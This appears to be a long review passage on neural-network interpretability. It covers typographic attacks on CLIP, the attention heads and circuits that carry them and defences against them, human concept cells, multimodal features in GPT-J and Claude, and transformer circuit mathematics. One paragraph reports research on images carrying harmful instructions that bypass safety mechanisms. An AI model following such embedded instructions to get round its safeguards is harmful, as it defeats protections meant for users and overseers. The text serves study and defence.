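They then used the neurons to design pictures that would fool CLIP without containing any writing. For a pair of categories such as dogs and deer, they took the neurons that do most to separate the two and looked up which other concepts those neurons respond to. An image generator then drew scenes containing those concepts. For dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when they started from random neurons. For the other four pairs they tried, the average was between 5.3 and 8. So the concepts that share a neuron help predict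 CLIP's mistakes, although most of the pictures failed to fool it.

Rajaram found in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) that removing all the neurons in a circuit protects CLIP from attacks with text. This supports a causal role for neurons, but it doesn't show that any one multimodal neuron is responsible.

### Attention heads that carry text

The most detailed causal evidence concerns attention heads in CLIP's vision transformers. These models divide a picture into square patches and treat each one as a token. They also add a class token that gathers information from the patches. Its final vector represents the whole picture.

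In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added misleading words to photographs and trained simple classifiers to identify both the object and the word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the model. Attention layers added the information about the word, and MLP layers tended to reduce it.

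To find the heads responsible, the team measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on patches containing text. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched heads off one at a time, leaving a head off only if that helped against the attacks. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, this selected 8 of the 144 heads. Switching off those 8 raised the model's accuracy on photographs with misleading words from 46.9 to 66.8 percent.

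They also varied how much the selected heads attended to the patches instead of the class token. The more the heads attended to the patches, the stronger the attacks became. This graded response is good evidence that the heads carry the text that misleads CLIP.

Switching off the heads also removes much of the model's ability to read. On a word-recognition test, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 55.5 to 25 percent. Hufe and colleagues also tried a cruder defence, using separate software to find and blur the text in each picture. All five models they tested resisted the attacks better with blurring than with the heads switched off. However, blurring has to be done for every picture, and it doesn't help explain how CLIP works.

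A CLIP-based model that diagnoses skin lesions has little need to read text, and a mistake could be serious. Adding text to the images lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and switching off the heads raised it back to 81.4 percent.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for the connections between heads and MLP layers that transmit an attack. They compared activations with and without the added text, then subtracted the difference along those connections. This cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1 to 2.8 percent, while doing the same to random circuits of equal size didn't have this effect. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 34.7 to 50.0 percent, below the 57.0 percent for clean ones, so stopping CLIP from choosing the written word doesn't always make it choose the right object.

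Changes in early layers already helped. This could be consistent with what Hufe and colleagues found, because their classifiers used only the class token, and information about text could be present in the patches before the heads move it to that token.

A circuit found this way depends partly on the pictures used to extract it. When Żukowska and colleagues used different pictures to extract circuits for the same kind of object, two circuits shared 60 to 80 percent of their combined connections.

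Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, identified text-reading heads with a different method that doesn't require labelled pictures. On 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, five CLIP transformers averaged 55.1 percent accuracy without a defence, 66.1 with Dyslexify and 70.8 with the new method. Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to the captions and leaves the image side unchanged, reached 63.6.

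Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. In the largest model, this reduced the accuracy loss on ordinary pictures from 2.9 points to 0.4. Many heads fell between the text-reading and object-reading groups, and the team left them unclassified.

All these experiments used vision transformers. The results show that written words influence the model's answer through a limited set of attention heads, but the experiments don't test the multimodal neurons of the ResNet models in which OpenAI discovered the attacks.

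### Are newer models still vulnerable?

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them. They also made a clean version of each picture for comparison by covering the writing with the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

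| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The two CLIP models in the table chose the written word more often than the object. Across 99 models that match pictures with text, the written word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. With the word present, versions of one CLIP architecture scored from 68.4 to 91.8 percent, depending on their training data.

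The other six models in the table write answers to questions about pictures. GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) were the least affected, but the test doesn't include their successors.

The LLaVA models all process pictures with OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, a CLIP model. On its own, it chose the right object only 33.9 percent of the time, but with a 34-billion-parameter language model attached, the figure was 84.9 percent. CLIP's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify the object. LLaVA receives the vectors for the individual patches, which may carry that information. Hufe and colleagues warn that their defence may not work well for such models because it changes only the class token. A larger language model doesn't always help. Gemma 3 scored 58.1 percent with 4 billion parameters and 52.0 percent with 12 billion.

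Text in an image can also contain instructions. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) studied attacks that put harmful instructions into images to bypass a model's safety mechanisms. Unlike labels that make a model mistake one object for another, these attacks could work better on models that read text better. Vulnerability varied so much between models that the researchers ruled out a single defence for all of them.

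## Do such neurons exist in the human brain and in transformers?

Researchers found the brain cells that gave multimodal neurons their name while studying eight patients with severe epilepsy. Drugs had failed to control the patients' seizures, so doctors implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The electrodes carried wires thin enough for researchers to record single cells while the patients looked at pictures.

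Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for long-term memory. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient, and noted which pictures made any cell respond. In a later session they showed three to eight different pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object that had made a cell respond, mixed with other pictures.

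They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and the rest were groups of a few cells whose signals the wire couldn't separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and these responded to 2.8 percent of the pictures on average. Of the 132, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or food. A unit counted as one of the 51 only if its firing separated, for example, seven pictures of one actress from all the other pictures better than it separated any of 99 random sets of seven.

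One cell fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It barely fired for most of the other 80 pictures and didn't respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other images of Catwoman. It also fired for the written words "Halle Berry", which look nothing like her face.

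A third recording suggests that the responses follow what the patient thinks a picture shows. The unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

Responses to names were uncommon. The team tested written names in 18 of the 21 recording sessions, and 8 of the 132 responsive units fired for both a person or thing and its name, but for no other name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name, which is a higher share. It calls only those 86 units "concept cells". The shares aren't directly comparable, because the 2005 team's 132 units included many that responded to several pictures.

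### Are these grandmother cells?

According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientists Lettvin and Konorski separately proposed in the 1960s that small groups of cells, or even single cells, might stand for particular things. Such cells are called "grandmother cells" after Lettvin's example of a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother. Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found cells that each stand for one thing only, although the Aniston cell looks like a good candidate.

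They gave three reasons to doubt that each cell responded to only one thing. Some units responded to more than one person or object. A session lasted about half an hour, so the team could test only a tiny fraction of the things a cell might respond to. And even in that short time they found pictures that made cells respond, which would be surprising if each cell responded to only one thing.

The last reason is easier to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a person can recognize 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responds to only one of them. A set of 90 pictures would then get a response from fewer than 1 cell in 100. The researchers got a response from more than 1 unit in 8. The gap would shrink if more cells respond to familiar things, since the researchers chose familiar pictures and then retested the ones that had drawn responses. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest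 that many cells also respond to other things that nobody found.

The team also rejected the opposite extreme, in which recognizing anything takes a pattern of activity across a huge number of cells. Each cell should then respond to many pictures, but most of these cells responded to very few.

*An extension of the localist representation theory* argues instead that the brain makes wide use of grandmother cells. It cites a cell that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. But that cell also fired, more weakly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg, and the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in *Friends*. Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to define the term. These cells don't qualify if a grandmother cell must respond to one person and nobody else, but some may qualify if it's enough that strong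 firing reliably indicates one person.

### How far does the comparison with CLIP go?

Like the neurons Goh and colleagues found in CLIP, the Berry cell responds to photographs, a drawing and a written name. CLIP's Trump neuron also fires a little for Mike Pence, much as the Winfrey cell fires a little for Goldberg. The responses may also form in similar ways. Quian Quiroga and colleagues think their cells probably acquired these responses as the patients saw different pictures and words connected with the same person, and CLIP's training captions also connect pictures with names.

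But concept cells probably do a different job from CLIP's multimodal neurons. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, so recognition probably doesn't depend on concept cells. The 2005 team suggested that the cells help turn what a person sees into lasting memories. CLIP has no memory of earlier pictures, and its multimodal neurons are in a layer that feeds directly into its output.

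The cells start firing about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes evidence that their firing also changes with what the person consciously perceives, whereas CLIP computes the same activations every time it receives the same picture.

Sampling is the biggest obstacle to a closer comparison. Goh and colleagues could search millions of images for whatever activated a CLIP neuron, even weakly, but nobody can do this with the Berry cell. Doctors chose the electrode locations for medical reasons, and the patient saw fewer than about a hundred pictures in a session, so the cell could also respond to something unrelated that none of those pictures showed.

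### Neurons in a language model trained only on text

CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together, so it isn't surprising that pictures and words became linked. A stricter test is to connect an image model trained without language to a language model trained without images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) examines such a combination.

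The image model, BEIT, divides a picture into 196 patches and produces a vector for each. One linear layer, a grid of weights with no nonlinearity, converts these into vectors of the size the language model GPT-J takes as input. Training on captioned pictures changed only this layer and left GPT-J's 6 billion parameters fixed. GPT-J receives the 196 vectors followed by the words "A picture of" and continues the text.

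The team tested whether the linear layer does all the translating by turning an image patch of a horse into something close to GPT-J's vector for "horse". They looked up the five tokens nearest to each converted patch. For a picture of a snowboarder, these included "heels", "merits" and "vanilla". Across 1,000 pictures, the nearest tokens matched the picture no better than tokens near random vectors did. This suggests that much of the translation happens inside GPT-J, although the converted patches could contain information that a nearest-token search can't find.

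To find the neurons responsible, the team took the first noun in each caption and gave every neuron a score:

score = z × (∂y/∂z)

Here z is the neuron's value at one image patch and y is the logit of the noun. The derivative ∂y/∂z measures how much the logit would rise if z rose slightly. If z is 3 and the derivative is 0.2, the score is 0.6, which is a rough estimate of how much the logit would fall if the neuron were switched off. One backward pass gives the scores of all the neurons, so there's no need to switch them off one by one.

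Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The team passed this vector through GPT-J's output step to see which words it makes more likely. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, which responds to horses in pictures, the words included "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Only about half of the high-scoring neurons gave mostly real English words. The rest gave word fragments, punctuation or other meaningless text. Most of the high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28.

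The team then switched off neurons in order of their scores. Removing the top 6,400, about 1.4 percent of GPT-J's neurons, cut the probability of the noun by 80 percent on average. Removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

The captions are better evidence than the size of that drop, because the team had picked the neurons for their estimated effect on that noun. Turning off 50 neurons changed "a man surfing on a wave" to "a man in a kayak on a lake", and turning off 100 changed "a dog with a cat" to "a lion and a zebra". GPT-J's new captions were still fluent. Removing random neurons left both captions unchanged, even when 6,400 were removed. Removing thousands of high-scoring neurons sometimes did broader damage. For example, the caption for a cake with a message on it became "the day".

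"Multimodal" means something different here than it does in CLIP. These neurons take in image content and push the model towards related words. The experiments don't test whether neuron 2019 also fires when GPT-J reads about horses. The neuron must have had some use in text, since it was trained only on text, but that use could be broader or narrower than "horse".

### One shared concept or two overlapping responses?

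A unit can respond to both the word "horse" and a photograph of a horse for either of two reasons. The network may have a single representation of horses that it uses for both words and images. Or two separate representations may happen to overlap in one unit, as cat faces and car fronts do in a neuron of InceptionV1. The inputs that activate the unit most could look the same in both cases, especially since pictures and words about horses often occur together.

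Interventions can help show whether text and images share a concept in the model. If they do, switching the unit off should impair the model's handling of both the word and the photograph, and a change that researchers derive from text should have the same effect when they apply it to an image. The unit's relative responses should also match, so a unit that responds more to "pony" than to "cow" in text should also respond more to pictures of ponies than to pictures of cows.

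*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) criticizes earlier research on speech for measuring how far the neurons for spoken and written input overlapped without testing whether the model relied on them. The 2005 brain recordings have the same limit, since the researchers observed the cells without altering them.

### Learned features that respond to images

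Much of the later research studies features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responds to photographs of the bridge.

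The autoencoder learned only from activations that Claude produced on text, though Claude itself, unlike GPT-J, accepts images. An autoencoder trained on both might have combined an image pattern and a text pattern that Claude keeps separate. This one was trained without image activations, so its response to photographs is good evidence that Claude's activations for the bridge point in a similar direction for text and photographs. The team chose the four features it examined closely because they were easy to interpret, so these four don't show how common such features are.

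In October 2025, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar of Anthropic's interpretability team published *Visual Features Across Modalities*. They gave Claude models faces drawn with keyboard characters and faces written as SVG, a code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes. A feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages also responded to the keyboard characters and SVG circles that represented eyes.

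The response depended on the rest of the drawing. An "@" alone didn't activate the eye feature, but an "@" after a couple of lines that looked like the top of a head did. When the researchers moved the eyes in front of everything else in the file, the response disappeared, because the model processes the file in order and had not yet reached the face. In a drawing of a dog, moving the mouth away from the eyes made a "mouth" feature respond to the dog's red collar instead.

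The team also used ordinary sentences about smiles, cats and so on to find features in a Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model, then strengthened or suppressed those features while the model drew a face in SVG. Suppressing a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and suppressing it about half as much produced a straight mouth. Strengthening "say cat" added ears and whiskers. Features that predict a word worked better for steering the drawing than features that respond to it.

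So a feature found in prose can control a drawing, which would be hard to explain if its responses to the two overlapped only by accident. But the model received and produced only text, not images. Anthropic presented the results as preliminary.

### How much do vision-language models share?

Many vision-language models attach an image encoder to a language model and train the combination on pictures and text. Researchers who count shared features in such models usually find few. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, labelled the first 5,000 features of an autoencoder for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 (under 5 percent of those classified) as multimodal.

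That count depends heavily on the similarity cutoff. Another AI model described each feature twice, once from its top images and once from its top texts, and the team called a feature multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. With a cutoff of 0.8, 132 of 249 features qualified. With 0.7, 223 would have qualified, and with 0.9, only 23.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found an even sharper split in the final vectors of CLIP and three other models. For each feature they calculated

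image share = average activation on images / (average on images + average on text)

A fully shared feature would score about 0.5. Most features scored close to 0 or 1, and those that contributed most were almost all at the extremes. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes the same tendency. This doesn't contradict Goh and colleagues, because "text" here means captions processed by CLIP's text encoder, not pictures of words.

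But part of the split comes from the autoencoder, which keeps only the highest-scoring features for each input and sets the rest to zero. If a "surfing" direction scores 5 on photographs of surfers and 3 on captions about them, and the cutoff is 4, the feature will seem to respond only to images, even though the captions also point partly in its direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features that fired almost exclusively for images or almost exclusively for text, even though their directions were nearly useless for telling the two apart. They also found pairs of features, one for images and one for text, that pointed in similar directions and fired for matching pictures and captions.

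The amount of sharing also changes with depth. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) divided the activations at three layers of two models into 8,192 regions each. They called a region mixed if images and text each made up less than 80 percent of it.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.7% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

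The difference fits how the models receive images. LLaVA gets them only at the input, while Qwen3-VL adds image information again at several early layers. The mixed regions that Kachko and colleagues chose as examples made sense, such as one for rockets and another for polar bears.

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for single neurons. Human raters wrote separate descriptions of what a neuron in LLaVA-NeXT responded to in images and in text, then judged whether the two matched. The shares of multimodal neurons and multimodal autoencoder features both rose through the layers. The raters found neurons only slightly less interpretable than features, but a far larger share of neurons than of features responded meaningfully only to text.

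However, the sharing in the deeper layers may come too late to matter much. When the team erased everything at the image positions after layer 12, the model's descriptions of pictures remained coherent, which suggests that the information had already moved to the text positions. The team also tried to change the descriptions by adding vectors at the image positions. This worked with vectors derived from other images, and the model described a picnic when a picture of hay bales was steered towards "pizza", but vectors derived from text did no better than random ones.

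Kachko and colleagues were more successful at influencing the model across images and text. But they moved each activation partway towards the centre of a region, which overwrites part of the original activation. Their result is therefore weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses one code for both images and text.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) seems to suggest more sharing. LLaVA activated largely the same features when asked "What is a clock?" and when asked to describe a picture of a clock. But the features for the picture came from the model's written answer, so the comparison was partly between two texts about clocks. The paper calls the finding qualitative.

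Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked whether models use the same parts to do a task with pictures as with text. They tested three models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on picture and text versions of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a photograph or in a list of words. For each version of a task, they found a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounted for over 80 percent of the model's performance.

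On average, the two versions shared only 18 percent of these parts. At the positions of the picture or the list, the overlap was close to zero after correcting for chance. It was 12 percent at the positions of the question, even though the question was nearly the same in both versions, and 38 percent where the model produced the answer.

The team then swapped parts between the two versions. At the question and answer positions, parts from one version could replace those from the other with little loss. At the positions of the picture or list, swapping worked no better than using random parts. So a model can process pictures and text in equivalent ways without using the same neurons, and counting shared neurons would not reveal this.

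Activations at the picture positions became more like those for the matching text only in later layers. Nikankin and colleagues copied these later activations back into earlier layers and reran the rest of the model. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between pictures and text. They tried many pairs of layers and kept the best, which may exaggerate the gain, but the same procedure usually helped less on the text versions of the tasks.

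## How can a transformer be rewritten so that its parts can be read?

Each layer of a trained transformer is stored as a few large grids of numbers, laid out so that a processor can multiply them quickly. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues rearranged the same arithmetic into a form that people can read. This form would be "horribly inefficient" to run, but each of its terms connects one word to another. They acknowledged that most of the mathematics had appeared in earlier papers, and their contribution was to use it for reverse engineering.

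Their small models, which left out the MLP layers, typically had 12 heads in each attention layer. Each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers.

### A running sum with no preferred axes

The residual stream at each position starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that token, and then grows layer by layer:

x_final = x₀ + (output of layer 1) + (output of layer 2) + …

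A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product back. Apart from normalization, discussed below, nothing else happens to the stream.

As a result, the individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything. Someone could rotate the whole space, so that a direction along the third coordinate now runs across hundreds of coordinates, and the model would give the same output as long as they also rotated every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. Neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons.

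Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model with 200 million parameters. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. But in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took values far outside the usual range. When the team trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers, these outliers disappeared and the model learned just as well, so a transformer doesn't need special coordinates. They suspect that ordinary training produces the outliers because it uses Adam, a common algorithm that scales its updates separately for each weight, but they didn't prove it.

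### Virtual weights

A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative, so a layer can use information from a much earlier one. Multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives the virtual weights between them, which describe how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates. An early component writes in the direction (1, 2), and a later component reads with the weights (3, −1). The virtual weight is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, so one unit of output from the early component adds 1 to the later one's input. If the later component's weights were (2, −1), the virtual weight would be zero, and the early component would add nothing to the later one's input, even though both use the same two coordinates.

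Many components share the stream's limited space, so it matters that they don't all have to interact. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer with MLP layers, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons free up space by reading information and writing out its negative. They preferred to study virtual weights rather than the stream itself because so many messages overlap in it.

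### Heads add up

The usual description of an attention layer makes its heads look entangled. The layer stacks the result vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. But that matrix can be cut into blocks of columns, one for each head:

[W_O¹ W_O² …] × [r¹ stacked on r² …] = W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + …

Here r¹ is the first head's result and W_O¹ is its block of the matrix. The right-hand side is a sum, so each head adds to the stream independently of the other heads in its layer.

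### The two halves of a head

A head computes its output in three steps. It turns the stream at each position j into a shorter value vector, v_j = W_V x_j. For the position i that it is writing to, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Then it converts the result back to the size of the stream by multiplying by W_O. Together, these steps give

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

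A_ij is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. The matrices W_O and W_V appear only as a product, which Elhage and colleagues call the OV (output-value) circuit. This circuit determines what the head copies from a position it attends to.

To compute the shares, the head makes a query vector W_Q x_i for the position it is writing to and a key vector W_K x_j for each position it could attend to. The dot product of a query and a key is a score, and a softmax turns each position's scores into shares that add up to 1:

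A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Here x has one column for each token. A position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The product W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK (query-key) circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. Queries and keys have no fixed meaning individually, because rotating both together leaves the attention scores unchanged.

(Some texts write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the matrices. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), for example, defines the OV matrix as W_V W_O.)

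### A head worked by hand

Take the phrase "keep that in" and a residual stream with two coordinates. Let the three tokens have these vectors:

- keep = (2, 0)
- that = (1, 1)
- in = (0, 1)

The head's queries, keys and values are single numbers. Let W_Q = (0, 1), W_K = (1, 0) and W_V = (1, −1), and let W_O be the column (1, 3).

The query for "in" is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The keys for "keep", "that" and "in" are 2, 1 and 0, so the scores are also 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total, 11.11. Doing the same for the other two positions gives the whole attention pattern:

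| Position | Attention to "keep" | Attention to "that" | Attention to "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" | 1 | – | – |
| "that" | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| "in" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The values of the three tokens are 2, 0 and −1. At the position of "in", their weighted average is 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 0 − 0.090 × 1 = 1.24. Multiplying by W_O gives (1.24, 3.72), which the head adds to the stream, changing the vector at "in" from (0, 1) to (1.24, 4.72).

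The word "that" gets about a quarter of the attention but contributes nothing, because its value is zero. An attention pattern alone is therefore an unreliable guide to what a head does.

The combined matrices give the same result without computing queries, keys or values. W_O W_V has the rows (1, −1) and (3, −3), and it turns "keep" into (2, 6), "that" into (0, 0) and "in" into (−1, −3). The attention-weighted average of these three vectors is again (1.24, 3.72).

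### Multiplying out the paths

The embedding matrix W_E turns a token into its starting vector in the stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

A model with no layers at all computes

logits = W_U W_E t

where t stands for the current token. This is a table with a row and a column for every token, and it can describe only how likely one token is to follow another. Such pairs are called bigrams. The best the model can do is learn their statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

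With one attention layer, the final vector is the embedding plus the heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the brackets, just as a(b + c) becomes ab + ac:

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

This is called path expansion because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The first term is the direct path, which skips every head. Each of the other terms starts at one source token, j, and goes through one head, h.

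In the example, suppose the logit for "mind" is the second coordinate of the final vector. The logit is then 4.72, with 1 from the direct path and 3.72 from the head. In a model with layers, the direct path no longer has to match the bigram statistics exactly. It supplies whatever the heads leave out, often pairs like "Barack Obama" that don't follow from a general rule of grammar.

The formula is not quite linear, because the attention pattern also depends on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice on the same text, recording each head's attention pattern on the first run and holding those patterns fixed on the second. The logits are then a sum of contributions from the tokens.

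Researchers still use frozen attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that freezing a pattern leaves unexplained why the head attended where it did. For instance, a model may answer "B" to a multiple-choice question because a head attended to option B, but the interesting part is how the head selected that option.

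### Skip-trigrams

After path expansion, each head in a one-layer model has two tables, both with a row and a column for every vocabulary token. The expanded QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one. The expanded OV circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives the effect of any attended token on the logit of any next token.

A large entry in each table together makes a pattern of three tokens, "A … B C". If A appeared earlier and the current token is B, the head makes C more likely. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens can come between A and B. In "keep … in mind", A is "keep", B is "in" and C is "mind".

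The team searched the tables for large entries and published the full lists and a hand-picked selection. One skip-trigram was "Israel … K" followed by "nes", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is called the Knesset.

Most of the heads mainly copied, making tokens from earlier in the text more likely to appear again, but only where they could plausibly come next. Some specialized in a quirk of how models split text into tokens. "Ralph" with a space before it may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". When the current token was "R", these heads attended back to the complete name and predicted "alph".

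### Why "keep" also predicts "in bay"

A head that learns the common phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

The reason is that the head splits each skip-trigram between two tables. The QK circuit determines how much "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The OV circuit determines what "keep" does to the next word, and it gets no information about which word attended to it. The effect on the logit is roughly a product:

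effect(A, B, C) = f₁(A, B) × f₂(A, C)

Suppose "in" and "at" each give "keep" half of their attention, and the OV circuit adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends fully to "keep". The head then has these effects:

| Text so far | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | +2 | +2 |
| "keep … at" | +2 | +2 |

This head can weaken "in bay" only by making "in" attend less to "keep", which also weakens "in mind", or by reducing how much "keep" raises the probability of "bay", which also weakens "at bay". The direct path can compensate by making "bay" less likely after "in", or a second head can take over one of the phrases.

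Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models. They did not measure how much the errors hurt performance or check whether larger models make them too. But they predicted a specific kind of mistake from the weights alone. Such mistakes are harder to find by testing a model on sentences, because a tester is unlikely to think of trying "keep at mind".

### What a list of skip-trigrams leaves out

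Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer model as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models. This is an approximation, because when a head attends more to one token, it attends less to others. They mention this in a footnote, but it matters more than that placement suggests.

In the example above, "keep" contributes 0.665 × 6 = 4.0 to the logit for "mind". If a word with the vector (5, 5) is inserted before "in", it adds nothing to the output because its value is zero, but it takes most of the attention because its score is 5. The share that goes to "keep" falls from 67 percent to about 5 percent, so its contribution to the logit for "mind" falls from 4.0 to about 0.3. The skip-trigram almost vanishes even though the entries for "keep", "in" and "mind" have not changed.

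Competition also lets a one-layer model do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can do. Imagine texts that consist of a colour, a shape and a question mark. The right answer is "yes" after "red circle" and "blue square", and "no" after "red square" and "blue circle". In a sum of skip-trigrams, each word adds a fixed amount to the score for "yes" over "no":

- red + circle and blue + square must both be positive
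- red + square and blue + circle must both be negative

That is impossible, since each pair of sums adds up to the same total, red + blue + circle + square. The direct path doesn't help, because it adds the same amount in all four cases.

Two attention heads can solve the problem. One attends almost entirely to "blue" if that word is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the shape and predicts "yes" for a circle and "no" for a square. The other head does the same with "red" and gives the opposite answers.

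The tables are exact, but a person can't work out a head's behaviour by reading one pair of entries at a time. How much this matters depends on the texts the model receives, because they determine which tokens compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues have the same difficulty in a much larger model. Their method breaks down the score a head gives to each position, but it doesn't automatically find the competing tokens that drew attention away.

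### A test for copying

These tables are too large to read entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would show whether a head copies, and they based it on eigenvalues. If multiplying a vector v by a matrix M only scales it, so that Mv = λv, then v is an eigenvector of M and λ is its eigenvalue.

For the expanded OV circuit, v stands for a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, a group of plural words might make one another more likely. A negative λ means that the group makes itself less likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the resulting score as

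copying score = (sum of eigenvalues) / (sum of their absolute values)

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. For random matrices, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common, so the score should be near 0. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive scores, which agreed with what the team saw in the tables.

A high score doesn't prove that a head copies every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

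| Effect on the logit of | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Token 2 | 3 | 4 |

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its copying score is 1, the maximum. But its diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on itself, are −1 and 4, so attending to token 1 makes token 1 less likely. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here 3. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues pointed out this weakness but kept the test because it agreed with their other checks.

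*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* later supported that decision for small attention-only models. It also measured copying from how heads behave on text, and in those models the results correlated well with the eigenvalue score.

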